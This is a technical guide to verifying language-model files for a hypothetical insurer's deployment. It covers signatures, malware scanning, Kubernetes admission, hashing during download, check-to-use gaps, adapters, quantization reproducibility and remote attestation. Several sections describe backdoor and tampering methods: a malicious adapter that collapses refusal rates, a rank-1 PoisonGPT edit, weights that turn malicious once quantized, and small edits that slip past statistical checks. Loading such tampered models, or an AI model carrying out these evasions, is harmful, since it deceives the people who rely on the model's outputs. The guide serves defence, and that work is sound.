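Even an invalid signature can cause a scanner to miss malware. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras took five ransomware programs that nearly all the antivirus products on VirusTotal recognised. They copied two certificates, with their signatures, from other files and attached each one to every program, making ten new files. The signatures couldn't verify because they belonged to different files, but 34 products that had caught the originals missed at least one of the copies, and the average detection rate fell by 20.7 per cent. The researchers believe that the products skip signed files or postpone scanning them to save time, and that many don't check the signatures properly.

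The test is nine years old, and it covered antivirus products, not model scanners. But the insurer could easily repeat the mistake, for example by exempting models from "verified" publishers to save an hour of scanning. It should scan both signed and unsigned models.

Scanners also raise false alarms, so the insurer shouldn't require a report with no findings. A member of the security team can examine a warning, decide that it is harmless and record the reason in the signed attestation. The attestation should also list the files that the scanner could read. Otherwise, a scanner that couldn't read a damaged file might produce the same clean result as one that had examined everything.

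The insurer's 30-day limit exists because scanners improve. A scan from January can't check for a technique that researchers first described in March. So the security team rescans the approved copy every week or two with the latest version of the scanner and signs a new attestation for the same digest. If a later scan finds something the first one missed, the team adds the digest to the withdrawal list, and each server won't load the model the next time the server starts.

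## Where and how to check a model before it loads

The insurer's policy protects a server only if a program applies it to the bytes the server loads. A check anywhere on the model's route can be correct when it runs, but somebody can change the files afterward.

### Five places for the check

| Place | Which bytes it sees | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hub or registry | The files the producer uploaded | The hub's own copy, the engineer's copy and the bucket |
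| Deployment pipeline | The copy that a job or an engineer downloads for approval | The files in the bucket |
| Cluster admission | None, only the text of a request to start the server | Every file, if the server downloads them later from a bucket |
| Download to the server | Every byte that arrives | The copy on the server's disk |
| Server process, just before loading | The bytes it reads from the disk | Only the weights in memory, if it loads exactly the bytes it hashed |

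Checking models at the hub helps the most people for the least work. In Sigstore's proposed design, the producer uploads the certificate and the proof from the transparency log with the model, so the hub can verify the signature once for thousands of users. But users who rely on that result have to trust the hub, and the check can't detect changes made to the files after they leave the hub.

The deployment pipeline is the series of steps that takes a model from download to production. It's the right place for slow work, such as running 2,000 old claims through the model or scanning it for malware. IBM's *Signature verification* describes a manual check for its Granite models. The user downloads the files with Git, checks that nobody has added, removed or modified any, and then runs a command that checks for IBM's identity. Like any one-off check, this doesn't cover later downloads from the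 bucket.

However, the pipeline can sign its conclusion for the servers to check, as with the promotion gate. Kubernetes does this for its own container images. According to its *One Signed Answer* (2026), users who want to check how an image was built must know, for every project they use, who builds the image, which identity signs its provenance and which repository it comes from. Few people do this. Kubernetes therefore publishes a signed summary of the verification. If the insurer's pipeline signed a similar summary that expired after 30 days, the policy's limit on old scans would still work.

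The server process can check the model's bytes immediately before it uses them. The Python library for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, has a function that computes the SHA-256 digest of a block of bytes in memory and compares it with a value from a metadata file. If the program then loads the model from that same block, nobody can swap the file between the check and the load. But the metadata file, like any stored digest, has to be somewhere the attacker can't write.

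This method is awkward for a 140 GB model. Model servers often map large files into memory, so the operating system reads each part from disk when the program first needs it. A server that hashes the file and then maps it may read it from disk twice, and the file can change between reads. Each type of model server would also need its own version of the check.

The download is usually the best compromise. One program fetches the files for every model server on the cluster, and it handles every byte.

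### What admission control can vouch for

Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods. All the containers in a pod run on the same machine and can share storage. When someone asks the cluster to create a pod, an admission controller can accept, change or reject the request before any of the pod's containers start. Companies already use admission controllers such as Kyverno to accept only container images that an approved publisher has signed.

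This works because the request can name an image by its digest. The controller verifies the signature for that digest, and the container runtime, which downloads images, accepts only content that matches the digest. The controller therefore never needs the image itself. The controller can also apply other rules from the policy. In *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026), a cluster read a model's bill of materials at admission and refused a correctly signed model because of its licence.

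A model in a bucket is different because the request to start the insurer's server contains only an address, such as `s3://insurer-models/claims-model-5/`. Suppose the admission controller approves this request at 3:00 a.m. The storage initializer starts to download the files a few seconds later and finishes at about 3:40. During the download, an attacker can replace any file that the initializer hasn't read yet. He could replace only the weights and leave the configuration alone.

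Kliukovkin acknowledges that an admission policy can consult a signature service or replace a changeable reference with a digest. But the controller can't reliably verify a model by reading it from the bucket. Kubernetes gives an external admission check at most 30 seconds to answer, which is too short to read 140 GB from most storage. Even if the check were faster, the server would download its own copy afterwards, and that copy could be different.

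Kliukovkin's study of KServe compares four ways to deliver a model to a server. Three of them package the model's files in OCI images, the standard format for container images.

| Path | Who downloads the model | Does the machine keep a copy for later starts? | Can admission control tie the reference to the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar: an image that runs as an extra container beside the server | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |
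| Image volume: an image that Kubernetes attaches to the server like a disk | Kubernetes, through the container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image that the storage initializer downloads | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Loose files in a bucket or on a hub | Storage initializer | No | No |

Both "yes" answers in the last column assume that the request names the image by digest. If it uses a tag such as "latest", someone can point the tag at a different image after admission.

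In the third row, the model is an OCI image that its producer may have signed, but admission control can't verify it. The storage initializer fetches the image after admission, and the request names the image only as an instruction to that program. Whether admission control can verify a model therefore depends on which component downloads it, whatever its format. Kliukovkin concludes that the policy should be enforced at admission if the reference can be tied to the bytes there, and otherwise where the bytes are transferred.

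He has a stake in the comparison because he wrote the code for the second and third paths. But the classification follows from how Kubernetes works, and the rule seems right.

The insurer could satisfy the first half of the rule by packaging its model as an image. Image volumes, proposed in Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* and on by default from Kubernetes 1.35, let containers share files without building them into the server's own image. In Kliukovkin's tests with 140 GB, the first start on a machine took 76 minutes with an image volume and 39 minutes with a bucket. The image volume was slower because the container runtime writes the image to disk and then unpacks it in a second pass. Later starts took 12 seconds with the image volume and 41 minutes with the bucket, so the image volume is slightly faster in total by the second start, at 77 minutes against 79.

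That only holds if the second start happens on the same machine. An insurer that rents a fresh machine every time would have to wait for the slow first download at every start. Admission controllers still need special configuration to find image volume references in a request. Later starts use the copy already on the machine, so the operator has to trust that nobody has changed it.

If the insurer keeps its models in its bucket, the check has to run during the download. Admission control can still reject any pod that would skip the check.

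### The check, step by step

The procedure below applies the insurer's policy during the download. In it, "require" means the program stops and refuses the model unless the condition holds.

```
 1.  want = read deployment settings
            (name "claims-model-5", root digest 4be1…c6d8,
             accepted signer, accepted certificate authority)
 2.  sig = fetch model.sig from the bucket
 3.  manifest = verify sig against the accepted signer, the authority,
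                the timestamp and the withdrawal list
     require manifest.name == want.name
     require manifest.root_digest == want.root_digest
     require valid attestations for provenance, test score and scan
 4.  for each file in manifest:
         for each piece of the file in the bucket:
             write the piece to the local copy
             add the piece to the file's hash
 5.      require hash == the digest listed for the file
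 6.  require that the bucket folder and the local copy contain
     no files except model.sig and those in manifest
 7.  make the local copy read-only
 8.  start the server with the local copy as its only source
 9.  record the time, server, model name, root digest, signer and result

     On any failure, error or timeout before step 8:
     delete the local copy, record the reason, don't start the server.
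```

Step 1 pins the version in settings that the attacker can't write to. Steps 2 and 3 handle only a few kilobytes, so they belong before the download. If the signer is wrong, the insurer finds out in seconds and avoids a 37-minute transfer.

A digest mismatch takes longer to detect. When the weights are in one file, the program can't compare the digest until the last byte arrives. If the producer split them into 1 GB shards for hashing, the program can stop at the first wrong shard. Each shard takes about 16 seconds to download at the speed in Kliukovkin's test.

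Step 6 is worth having even when a program downloads only the listed files and so would never fetch a malicious pickle file that someone had added to the bucket. An unexpected file means that somebody has written to the bucket, and the insurer would want to know. A program that copies the whole folder needs step 6 for safety, because it would download the malicious file too.

Step 8 is easy to get wrong because some libraries automatically download missing files from the hub, which would bring in unchecked bytes. Hugging Face's libraries have an offline setting that prevents this. The record in step 9 should go to a log outside the server, so an intruder on the server can't erase it.

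KServe's storage initializer can already decrypt a model inside protected hardware, but Kliukovkin leaves open whether the signature should cover the encrypted or the decrypted files. For the insurer, signing the decrypted files is better because its validation team tested those, and re-encrypting the model with a new key would change every digest of the encrypted files.

### What hashing costs

Step 4 hashes each piece as it arrives. A simpler program would download everything first and then read it from disk to hash it, and the difference in time is large. Kliukovkin measured both methods on a rented Amazon server with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB a second. The object store ran on the same machine, and the times are medians.

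| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 2,219.8 s (less than 0.1% difference) |
| Hashing in a separate pass | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download adds practically no time because the processor would otherwise be waiting for data. The separate pass adds little time at 14 GB because the files fit in the server's memory and the program can hash them from there. At 140 GB they don't fit, so the program has to read everything from the disk again. At 125 MiB a second this takes at least 18 minutes, which is most of the extra time measured.

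For the insurer's model, the separate pass adds 3,406.8 − 2,220.4 = 1,186.4 seconds, or about 20 minutes, to each start. Over 50 starts across a dozen servers, expensive machines would spend a total of 16.5 hours doing nothing useful.

These figures depend on a slow disk. The download ran at about 63 MB a second, while one processor core can hash about 1 GB a second, judging by the 14 GB result. On a server that downloads 4 GB a second, one core couldn't keep up, so the program would have to hash several files or shards at once. The separate pass would take far less than 20 minutes on a fast disk, but hashing during the download should still be more efficient because it avoids reading the files twice.

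Kliukovkin has so far measured only the hashing time. Verifying the signature takes additional time, but that time doesn't grow with the size of the model.

Hashing during the download also has a small disadvantage. It checks the bytes as they arrive, so it won't detect an error the disk makes when storing them. An operator who worries about this can hash the files again as the server reads them.

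### The check-to-use gap

A file can change after the check ends but before the server reads it. Security engineers call this long-standing software problem "time-of-check to time-of-use".

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had this problem until spring 2026. Like Transformers, it runs Python code from a repository only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* that the library first requested the configuration file and checked whether the model needed its own code. If the check passed, the library then requested the rest of the repository and loaded the model from that download. Unless the user had named a revision, each request fetched the latest version. If the repository changed between the two requests, the library could run code it had not checked.

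The main error was that the library made its decision about one set of files and then loaded another, though the interval was only about 0.3 seconds in their tests. The check was also part of the download function, so the library skipped the check when a user loaded a model from a folder on their own disk.

Hugging Face fixed this in version 0.38.0, released around 1 May 2026. According to GCVE's *GHSA-j7w6-vpvq-j3gm*, a copy of the maintainers' advisory, the fix moved the check into the one function that loads all such code, whether from the hub, a mirror or a local folder. Zaban and Shani also advise users to pin a revision so that both requests return the same files. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers recommended that users who couldn't upgrade at once search local copies for unexpected Python files, which Step 6 does automatically.

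The insurer's gap is longer than 0.3 seconds because the server still has to read 140 GB from the disk after the storage initializer exits, which would take about 18 minutes on Kliukovkin's machine. During that time, another container in the same pod could change the files if it has write access to them. So could an employee with permission to run commands inside the pod. Making the files read-only for the server doesn't stop either of them. The insurer should give no other container access to the model's folder, and should restrict who can run commands in production pods.

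Restarts can extend the gap to weeks. The storage initializer runs once, when the pod starts. If the model server crashes later, Kubernetes may restart only that container, which then loads the existing files without a new check. The insurer can have its server hash the files before every load, or it can replace the whole pod after a crash and accept another 40-minute download.

Caches cause a similar problem, because a server that finds its model in a cache skips the download and any check that runs during the download. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) lists a model cache for individual namespaces, the separate areas that teams have within a cluster. The system may reuse the result of an earlier check, but Kliukovkin insists that it store the result under the model's digest, never under its address. The address `claims-model-5/` may point to different files next month.

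### Failing closed

A program that fails closed refuses the model whenever verification fails or can't finish. Kliukovkin's design does this for every error, including a missing signature, an unreachable source of trusted keys and a crash of the verifying program. Otherwise an attacker could get past the check by deleting `model.sig` or blocking a connection.

His design also has a warn mode, which starts the server anyway and reports the problem as a status message, an event and a metric. This gives no protection, because the server has loaded the model by the time anyone reads the message. Zaban and Shani found an example of this problem in the Transformers library. On some code paths, the library did not retain which commit it had checked and could fetch newer code from the repository. It printed a warning about the new files and then ran them.

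Warn mode is useful for a few weeks when a company introduces the check. The insurer may find that three of its models have no signature and a fourth has an edited README, and can fix all four before a restart fails at night. The mode should have an end date, because a team that gets used to ignoring warnings will also ignore a serious one. Kliukovkin suggests moving one team at a time from warning to enforcement.

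Enforcement lets anyone who can write to the bucket stop every new server from starting by changing a single byte. Kliukovkin openly accepts this as the right trade-off. It also adds little risk, because the same attacker could already stop new servers from starting by deleting the model. The insurer is more likely to cause an outage itself, for example by letting a scan attestation expire or mistyping the signer's name.

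The insurer can limit the damage in several ways. The check runs only at startup, so running servers should stay up until their replacements have passed. The insurer can keep a second copy of the approved model in a different bucket, with different credentials, in case the first fails. Keeping the trusted keys on the server removes one network connection that could break. If everything fails at once, the claims handlers can read the claims themselves for a morning. An operator whose model does more urgent work would need a better fallback, but loading an unverified model would be a poor choice.

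Running out of memory can also cause failure. In Kliukovkin's tests with 140 GB, the storage initializer exceeded its memory limit, and Kubernetes kept stopping it until he quadrupled the limit. Operators should test the check with a full-size model.

The insurer also needs to test that the check refuses bad models. While working on KServe, Kliukovkin fixed two faults in its automated tests that could let them run against a half-started system. He argues that a security policy that silently stops working there is worse than none, because people rely on it. The insurer could keep five bad models: one without a signature, one with a changed byte, one with an extra file, one old version and one signed by a stranger. After every change to the cluster, a job would try to load all five and raise an alarm if any started.

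### Software that can do this now

KServe doesn't seem to have a built-in check yet. Kliukovkin's RFC #5789 proposes adding digest pinning and OMS signature verification to KServe's storage initializer. The check would first cover loose files in buckets and on hubs, and later the images that the initializer downloads itself. Admission checks can't cover either kind of download. The proposal was still under review in July 2026, and there is no clear record of a merge since.

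The closest existing tool is the model validation operator, which Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduced as an early proof of concept. An "operator" in this sense is a program that manages something on a Kubernetes cluster. It works as follows:

1. An administrator creates a resource that gives the path of the model, the path of its signature, and the identity that must have signed it.
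2. A team adds a label to each pod that should have its model checked.
3. When someone creates a pod with this label, the operator adds an init container to it, which is a container that must finish before the main one starts.
4. The init container runs the OMS verification tool on the model's files. If verification fails, it exits with an error and the pod doesn't start.

The operator therefore fails closed, and it checks the model files themselves even though it hooks into admission. In Sigstore's example, the required identity contains the version tag of the release workflow. If the producer signs from tagged releases, such a policy rejects an old release without a separate version rule.

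The operator has considerable limits. It checks only files on storage attached to the pod and has no part in KServe's downloads. An insurer that combined the two would have to make sure verification ran after the download, as a separate pass over the finished files. The operator supports one verification resource per namespace, so a team with two models from different producers would have to put them in separate namespaces. A pod without the label gets no check and no error, and adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. An admission rule that rejects unlabelled pods would prevent this.

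The example pod in Sigstore's announcement also attaches the model's storage without making it read-only, which an operator who copies it should change. Kliukovkin mentions that the project has a prototype that keeps checking the files while the server runs, which would help detect changes made after startup.

Since version 0.11, KServe (2023) has let administrators supply their own download container for chosen types of address. As another option, the insurer could write one for its bucket that follows the nine steps above and hashes the model during the download. This takes more work than installing the operator, and the insurer would have to maintain the program. The insurer would also need to block other routes, since KServe can load models from web addresses, Git repositories and attached volumes as well as from buckets.

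For a company with one important model, writing the download container is probably worth the effort. The program is small and reaches the cluster as a container image. The insurer can sign that image, name it by digest in the cluster's settings, and have the admission controller reject any pod that uses a different image.

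## Models altered after signing: fine-tuning, adapters and quantization

The check during download accepts only the bytes the producer signed, but many companies run a changed version of the model they downloaded. The insurer might train the model further on its own past claims (fine-tuning) and add a small file that specialises it in motor claims (an adapter). It might also store the result in 4 bits per weight instead of 16 (quantization) to fit the model on fewer expensive processors. These changes are legitimate, but each creates files that don't match the producer's manifest, so the check rejects them.

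### What a new signature covers

Whoever changes the model therefore has to sign it again. CoSAI treats a company that derives a new model as a producer, responsible for that model's provenance claims. The company may carry forward claims it has verified about the original, but not all of them apply to the new model. A statement that the base model was trained on dataset D is still true after quantization, but the base model's test score does not apply to the quantized version.

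A small change to a model can invalidate its earlier test scores. In an experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a model refused 98 to 99 per cent of a set of harmful requests. After the researchers merged a malicious adapter into it, it refused 9 to 10 per cent.

A new signature gives less assurance if an outsider made the change. Suppose the insurer skips its own quantization and downloads a volunteer's 4-bit copy, described as made from the producer's model. The producer signed the 16-bit weights, and the volunteer signed the 4-bit file. Both signatures are valid, but they show only who signed each file, not that the 4-bit file came from the producer's weights. A dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor during the conversion, and the signature on the result would still be valid.

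### The chain for the insurer's model

If the insurer makes all three changes itself, it needs a signed statement for each step, listing the digests of the inputs and the output. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The producer's data and base model | 4be1…c6d8 | Producer |
| Fine-tuning | 4be1…c6d8, old claims, training script | 70c2…5b1e | Insurer's training service |
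| Adapter training | 70c2…5b1e, motor claims, training script | a93f…08d4 | Insurer's training service |
| Merging | 70c2…5b1e and a93f…08d4 | e5d0…91aa | Insurer's conversion service |
| Quantization | e5d0…91aa, recipe, calibration data, build details | 1d88…f36c | Insurer's conversion service |
| Approval | 1d88…f36c, test score, malware scan | None | Validation and security teams |

A verifier starts with 1d88…f36c, the digest of the files the server will load. It finds the statement that lists this digest as its output, checks the signature and the signer, and reads the input digests. It then finds the statements that list those inputs as outputs, and repeats the process until it reaches the producer's release. The chain branches at the merging step, which has two inputs. If an engineer retrained the adapter on Thursday but quantized Tuesday's merged model, the chain leads to Tuesday's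 adapter, so the verifier can tell that the model doesn't include the new one.

As with the promotion gate, the deployment pipeline can follow the chain once and sign an approval for the servers to check. But the insurer should keep the merged 16-bit files, because nobody can repeat the quantization without them.

Some models arrive without an attestation chain, but their weights may still show where they came from. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare the weights of two models to find patterns left by shared training. On their benchmarks, which included GPT-2 models, the method perfectly separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantized descendants from unrelated models. It also correctly classified ten public LLaMA-2 models, three as related and seven as unrelated. The method could expose a false claim about a model's origin. But a copy with a backdoor is also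 a descendant of the original, so the method can't establish that a conversion was faithful.

### Adapters loaded while the server runs

The insurer may prefer not to merge the adapter, so that one server can use the same base model with different adapters for motor, home and travel claims. The usual kind of adapter is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

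*W*′ = *W* + *s* · *BA*

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* is 8,192 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 8,192, so together they have about 262,000 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many. That is still plenty for an attacker. The edit in PoisonGPT added a single column times a single row, so an adapter of rank 1 could carry it.

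When an adapter is stored separately from its base model, no single file contains the combined model that runs. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that a verifier has to check both the base and the adapter and preserve the cryptographic link between them. They add that current systems can't attest to such a composition while verifying its parts efficiently. The insurer can fill this gap with a short statement that lists the digests of the base, the adapter and the chat template, along with the loading settings. Its validation team would sign the statement after testing the combination.

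Timing is a further difficulty. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, part of the documentation for a widely used model server, explains that operators can name the adapters when the server starts or add them while it runs. The storage initializer exits before the server starts, so its check never sees an adapter that arrives later. There are three ways this can happen:

- A program sends the server a load request with a name and a path.
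- A request for an answer names an unknown adapter, and a plug-in looks for it in a local folder, a bucket or a Hugging Face repository.
- A program replaces a loaded adapter with new weights under the same name.

The replacement is the easiest to miss, because every later request still uses the name "motor-claims". The server's list of models doesn't help detect it either. The list can show a base model as an adapter's "parent", but the server takes this value from the operator's settings without verifying it.

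vLLM keeps the load requests off unless the operator turns on two settings, and its developers advise against using them in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. Red Hat (2026) recommends loading approved adapters only at startup, pinning each by its SHA-256 digest and rejecting any deployment that switches on loading at run time. It also recommends signing each adapter with a record of who trained it, on which base and with what data. This suits the insurer, whose motor-claims adapter might change four times a year. A restart for each change is a small price.

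An operator who really has to add adapters to a running server needs to repeat the load-time check for each one. Before the server reads the adapter, a separate program should verify that:

1. the adapter's files match a manifest from an accepted signer;
2. the base digest in the adapter's provenance record is that of the base model now in memory;
3. the validation team has approved this adapter with this base.

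The program should then load the adapter from a folder that nobody else can write to and record its digest, the time and the name requests will use for it. No other program should be able to send load requests. Red Hat suggests enforcing this with a network rule, and claims that the rule also blocks requests from a compromised helper container. It would not block them from a container in the same pod, because containers in a pod share a network address and traffic between them doesn't pass through the rule.

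### Why two honest conversions can differ

Quantization is harder to check than merging, because repeating it may not give the same bytes. The popular 4-bit formats in llama.cpp, the open-source program behind the GGUF format, divide the weights into small blocks. Each block stores a scale, along with a code from 0 to 15 for each weight, and the model uses scale × code (with an offset in some formats) in place of the original weight. A slightly different scale can change a weight's code. With a scale of 0.004, a weight of 0.0221 gets the code 6 and becomes 0.024, but with a scale of 0.0041, it gets the code 5 and becomes 0.0205.

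The program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. Its choice can depend on how the processor rounds. Many processors can multiply and add in one operation that rounds only at the end, which is called floating-point contraction. On a machine that keeps three digits, calculating 1.23 × 1.37 − 1.68 in two operations gives 0.01, because the product 1.6851 is first rounded to 1.69. Calculating it in one operation gives 0.0051. If two scales have almost the same error, a rounding difference like this can change which one the program keeps, and the block's codes may change as well.

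### What the publishers of 198 models disclosed

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, published in October 2026, Liu and Tsai measured how many popular GGUF models an outsider could rebuild bit for bit from what the publisher had disclosed. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and dropped two that contained no weights. They read only the header of one file from each of the other 198, which was enough to see what the publisher had recorded.

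To count as verifiable, a model needed retrievable 16-bit weights, retrievable calibration data if any was used, and a record of the quantizer's version and build environment. None of the 198 models met this standard, though the source weights and any calibration data were retrievable for 148. That figure is generous because it counts the parent's weights for a fine-tuned model. It falls to 111 if the repository itself has to contain the 16-bit file.

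The result of zero reflects poor record-keeping and isn't evidence that anyone tampered with these models. A GGUF header has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting. A verifier willing to guess the environment could have rebuilt at least three of the models.

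### The attempt to rebuild eight files

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories to find out what was missing. All four repositories came from one publisher, who discloses more than most. They compared the contents of every tensor and ignored the metadata, where the quantizer writes local file paths.

| File | From the published information alone | With the missing inputs, on x86 | With the missing inputs, on arm64 |
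|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | No match | No match | No match |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | Match | Match | Match |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B, 4-bit | No match | Match | Match |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B, 8-bit | No match | Match | No match |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit and 8-bit | No match | Match | Match |

On x86, the processor type in most servers, seven of the eight files matched once the researchers supplied the missing inputs. On arm64, which Apple's computers use, five matched.

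One missing input was the recipe. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard 4-bit conversion, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision, so the researchers read each tensor's number type from the published file and used the same types. The other missing input was the contraction setting. Turning contraction off with the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off` made the 4-bit Qwen3.5 files match on arm64 too. The x86 build already didn't use contraction.

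The 4-bit Qwen2.5 file came from an older release of llama.cpp. Because llama.cpp tailors its code to the machine that compiles it, the researchers needed the right combination of release and machine, which they never found. The two 8-bit failures on arm64 were harmless because, in each file, one tensor contained blocks of zeros that the two processor types store as different bytes with the same meaning. A digest comparison would still reject these files.

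In a separate test, Liu and Tsai converted one 16-bit model into four formats on an Apple computer and an x86 Linux machine. With the default settings, three of the four outputs differed between the machines. With contraction off, all four were identical. The change had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the measurement error. But in September 2026 the option wasn't the default, and a proposal to adopt it was still awaiting a decision.

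Many publishers run the model on sample text, called calibration data, to find which weights matter most, and the quantizer then preserves those weights more accurately. The researchers recomputed the file that records this, called an importance matrix, from the same text and model, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was about 0.005 per cent, yet using the recomputed file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized model. A verifier therefore needs the publisher's own importance matrix.

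The trial was small and used models far smaller than the insurer's. It covered llama.cpp's conversions, which run on ordinary processors, but not the formats that other tools produce on graphics processors. An additional model, from IBM, matched in both formats once the researchers had the recipe, so the findings apply to more than one producer. But they provide little evidence of how often an outsider would succeed with an average publisher.

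### Telling tampering from rounding

If a rebuilt model differs slightly from the published one, the size of the differences may help the verifier judge whether anyone tampered with it. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one comparison, differences that arose without tampering affected 0.22 per cent of the weights and typically moved them by 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a weight's code by one step, as a crude attacker would, typically shifted the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. Counting the larger shifts therefore reveals an attacker who changes many weights at random.

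But the method can miss edits that change too few weights. The detection threshold depends on how much the verifier knows about the original build, and in tests it ranged from 0.02 to 0.2 per cent of the weights. At 0.2 per cent, an attacker could hide about two million random edits in this model.

A careful attacker needs to change far fewer weights. The researchers edited only the row of weights that represents the word "hot", keeping every change too small for their tests to detect. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". This worked on two of the three sentences they tried. The same method might make the insurer's model favour "covered" over "excluded", and none of the study's statistical tests would detect it. Comparing digests exactly would, but only if conversion without tampering always produces the same bytes.

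### A signed manifest for the conversion

Liu and Tsai's remedy is to have whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion. For the insurer's model, the manifest might contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Source weights | The merged 16-bit model, e5d0…91aa |
| Recipe | 4-bit, with the number type of every tensor |
| Calibration data | The importance matrix, 77b3…40ce |
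| Build environment | llama.cpp b10448, gcc on x86-64, contraction off |
| Other components | Digests of the tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
| Result | 1d88…f36c |

Independent rebuilders could then repeat the conversion and publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a transparency log. Users would check these reports instead of repeating the conversion themselves. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false manifest, as long as the build settings allow only one correct result.

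Users also have to check that the source weights are the producer's. A volunteer usually converts the producer's safetensors files to a 16-bit GGUF file first, and the manifest names that intermediate file. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one model and got the same bytes, so this step can have a verifiable statement too.

The manifest doesn't make the inputs safe. It identifies the importance matrix but doesn't show that the volunteer chose it honestly. An attacker can also prepare 16-bit weights that behave well until someone quantizes them. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with an attack called Mind the Gap. Converting these weights correctly produces the malicious model, and every rebuilder reports a match. The insurer's validation team therefore has to test the 4-bit model, whatever it knows about the 16-bit one.

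### The IETF draft on model lifecycles

Sharif's Internet-Draft proposes a standard form for such chains, in which each statement contains the hash of the one before it. The quantization statement records digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the conversion tool, along with the size of the errors in each layer. Verifiers should reject a model whose errors exceed a set limit.

Liu and Tsai found that the draft doesn't require the calibration data, and that a digest of the tool identifies a program but doesn't specify how to build an equivalent one on another machine. Their edit to "hot" would also pass a test like an error limit. The March 2026 version describes only a single line of descent, with no statement for an adapter that joins a base model. Its procedure for checking a full chain goes from the deployment straight to the full-precision weights and skips the quantization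 statement, even though a dishonest converter would act at the quantization step.

Version 01, dated 26 August 2026, replaced the March version. It is still an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, so a supplier that claims to follow "the IETF standard" for model attestation is overstating the draft's status.

### Checking only a sample

Rebuilding a large model takes time, so a verifier might prefer to rebuild a few randomly chosen blocks. If *m* of *N* blocks have been altered, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *m*/*N*. The chance that *k* checks find at least one is

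*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ

If 10 of 1,000 blocks are altered, each check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. About 298 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is about 0.05. This calculation assumes that the verifier can pick the same block twice. If it never does, the exact formula in Liu and Tsai's paper applies, and 258 checks are enough.

Sampling works worst against a careful attacker who alters very few blocks. If only one block in a set of 1,000 is altered, the verifier has to check 950 of them for the same 95 per cent chance of finding it. The insurer's model has about 273 million blocks of 256 weights. If the attacker alters only the row for "covered", and that row has 8,192 weights, the change affects 32 blocks and the verifier has to check about 25 million. Those blocks would be scattered across the model, so the verifier would have to download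 practically all 140 GB of source weights to authenticate their inputs, and might as well repeat the whole conversion.

### Who should do the conversion

Quantizing in-house is the best choice for the insurer. It has fine-tuned the model on customers' claims and probably doesn't want to send the weights to anyone else. The llama.cpp conversion doesn't need a graphics processor and has to run only once per version. An intruder on the conversion machine could still tamper with the result, as happened at SolarWinds. To guard against this, the insurer can repeat the job on a second machine under a different administrator, with contraction off on both, and approve the model only if the digests match.

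A small company that runs a public model unchanged may reasonably trust a named quantizer instead. Its policy then needs two accepted signers, the producer for the source weights and the quantizer for the conversion. Without independent rebuilds, the quantizer has as much power over the model's behaviour as the producer. The company should choose a quantizer that publishes its source weights, recipe and importance matrix, so that others can repeat the conversion even if the company never does.

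The remaining option is to run the conversion on trusted hardware, which signs a report of which program ran on which inputs. Liu and Tsai reserve this for conversions that nobody can reproduce, which may include those run on graphics processors. They haven't built or tested such a system. Someone would still have to examine the conversion program beforehand, because the hardware would also sign an accurate report for a program that inserts a backdoor.

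## Checking the machine and the weights in its memory

When the load-time check succeeds, the insurer's download program logs that claims-model-5, with digest 4be1…c6d8, was accepted at 3:41 a.m. An intruder who controls the server's operating system can replace the checking program with one that accepts every model and writes the same log entry, so the entry is reliable only if the server has not been compromised. Even a correct check covers only the files as they arrived. The server answers from a copy of the weights in the memory of its graphics processors, and that copy can change after the check.

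An outside customer knows even less. Suppose the insurer sells claim summaries to a small broker and promises that version 5 writes them. If the insurer switches to a cheaper 4-bit copy during busy hours, the only change the broker sees is slightly different text. The broker has no model files to hash, and the insurer keeps the only log.

Remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a report of the software it has started, can help with both problems. Detecting changes in memory after loading requires further checks while the server runs.

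### Remote attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises this evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to send the machine confidential data.

For the insurer, the attester is the model server. The verifier is a small service that the security team runs on other machines, separate from the program that checks the model's files. The relying party is a key service. The bucket now holds an encrypted copy of the model, and the key service has the key.

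1. The server starts with code in read-only memory. This code hashes the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), records the hash and only then runs the bootloader.
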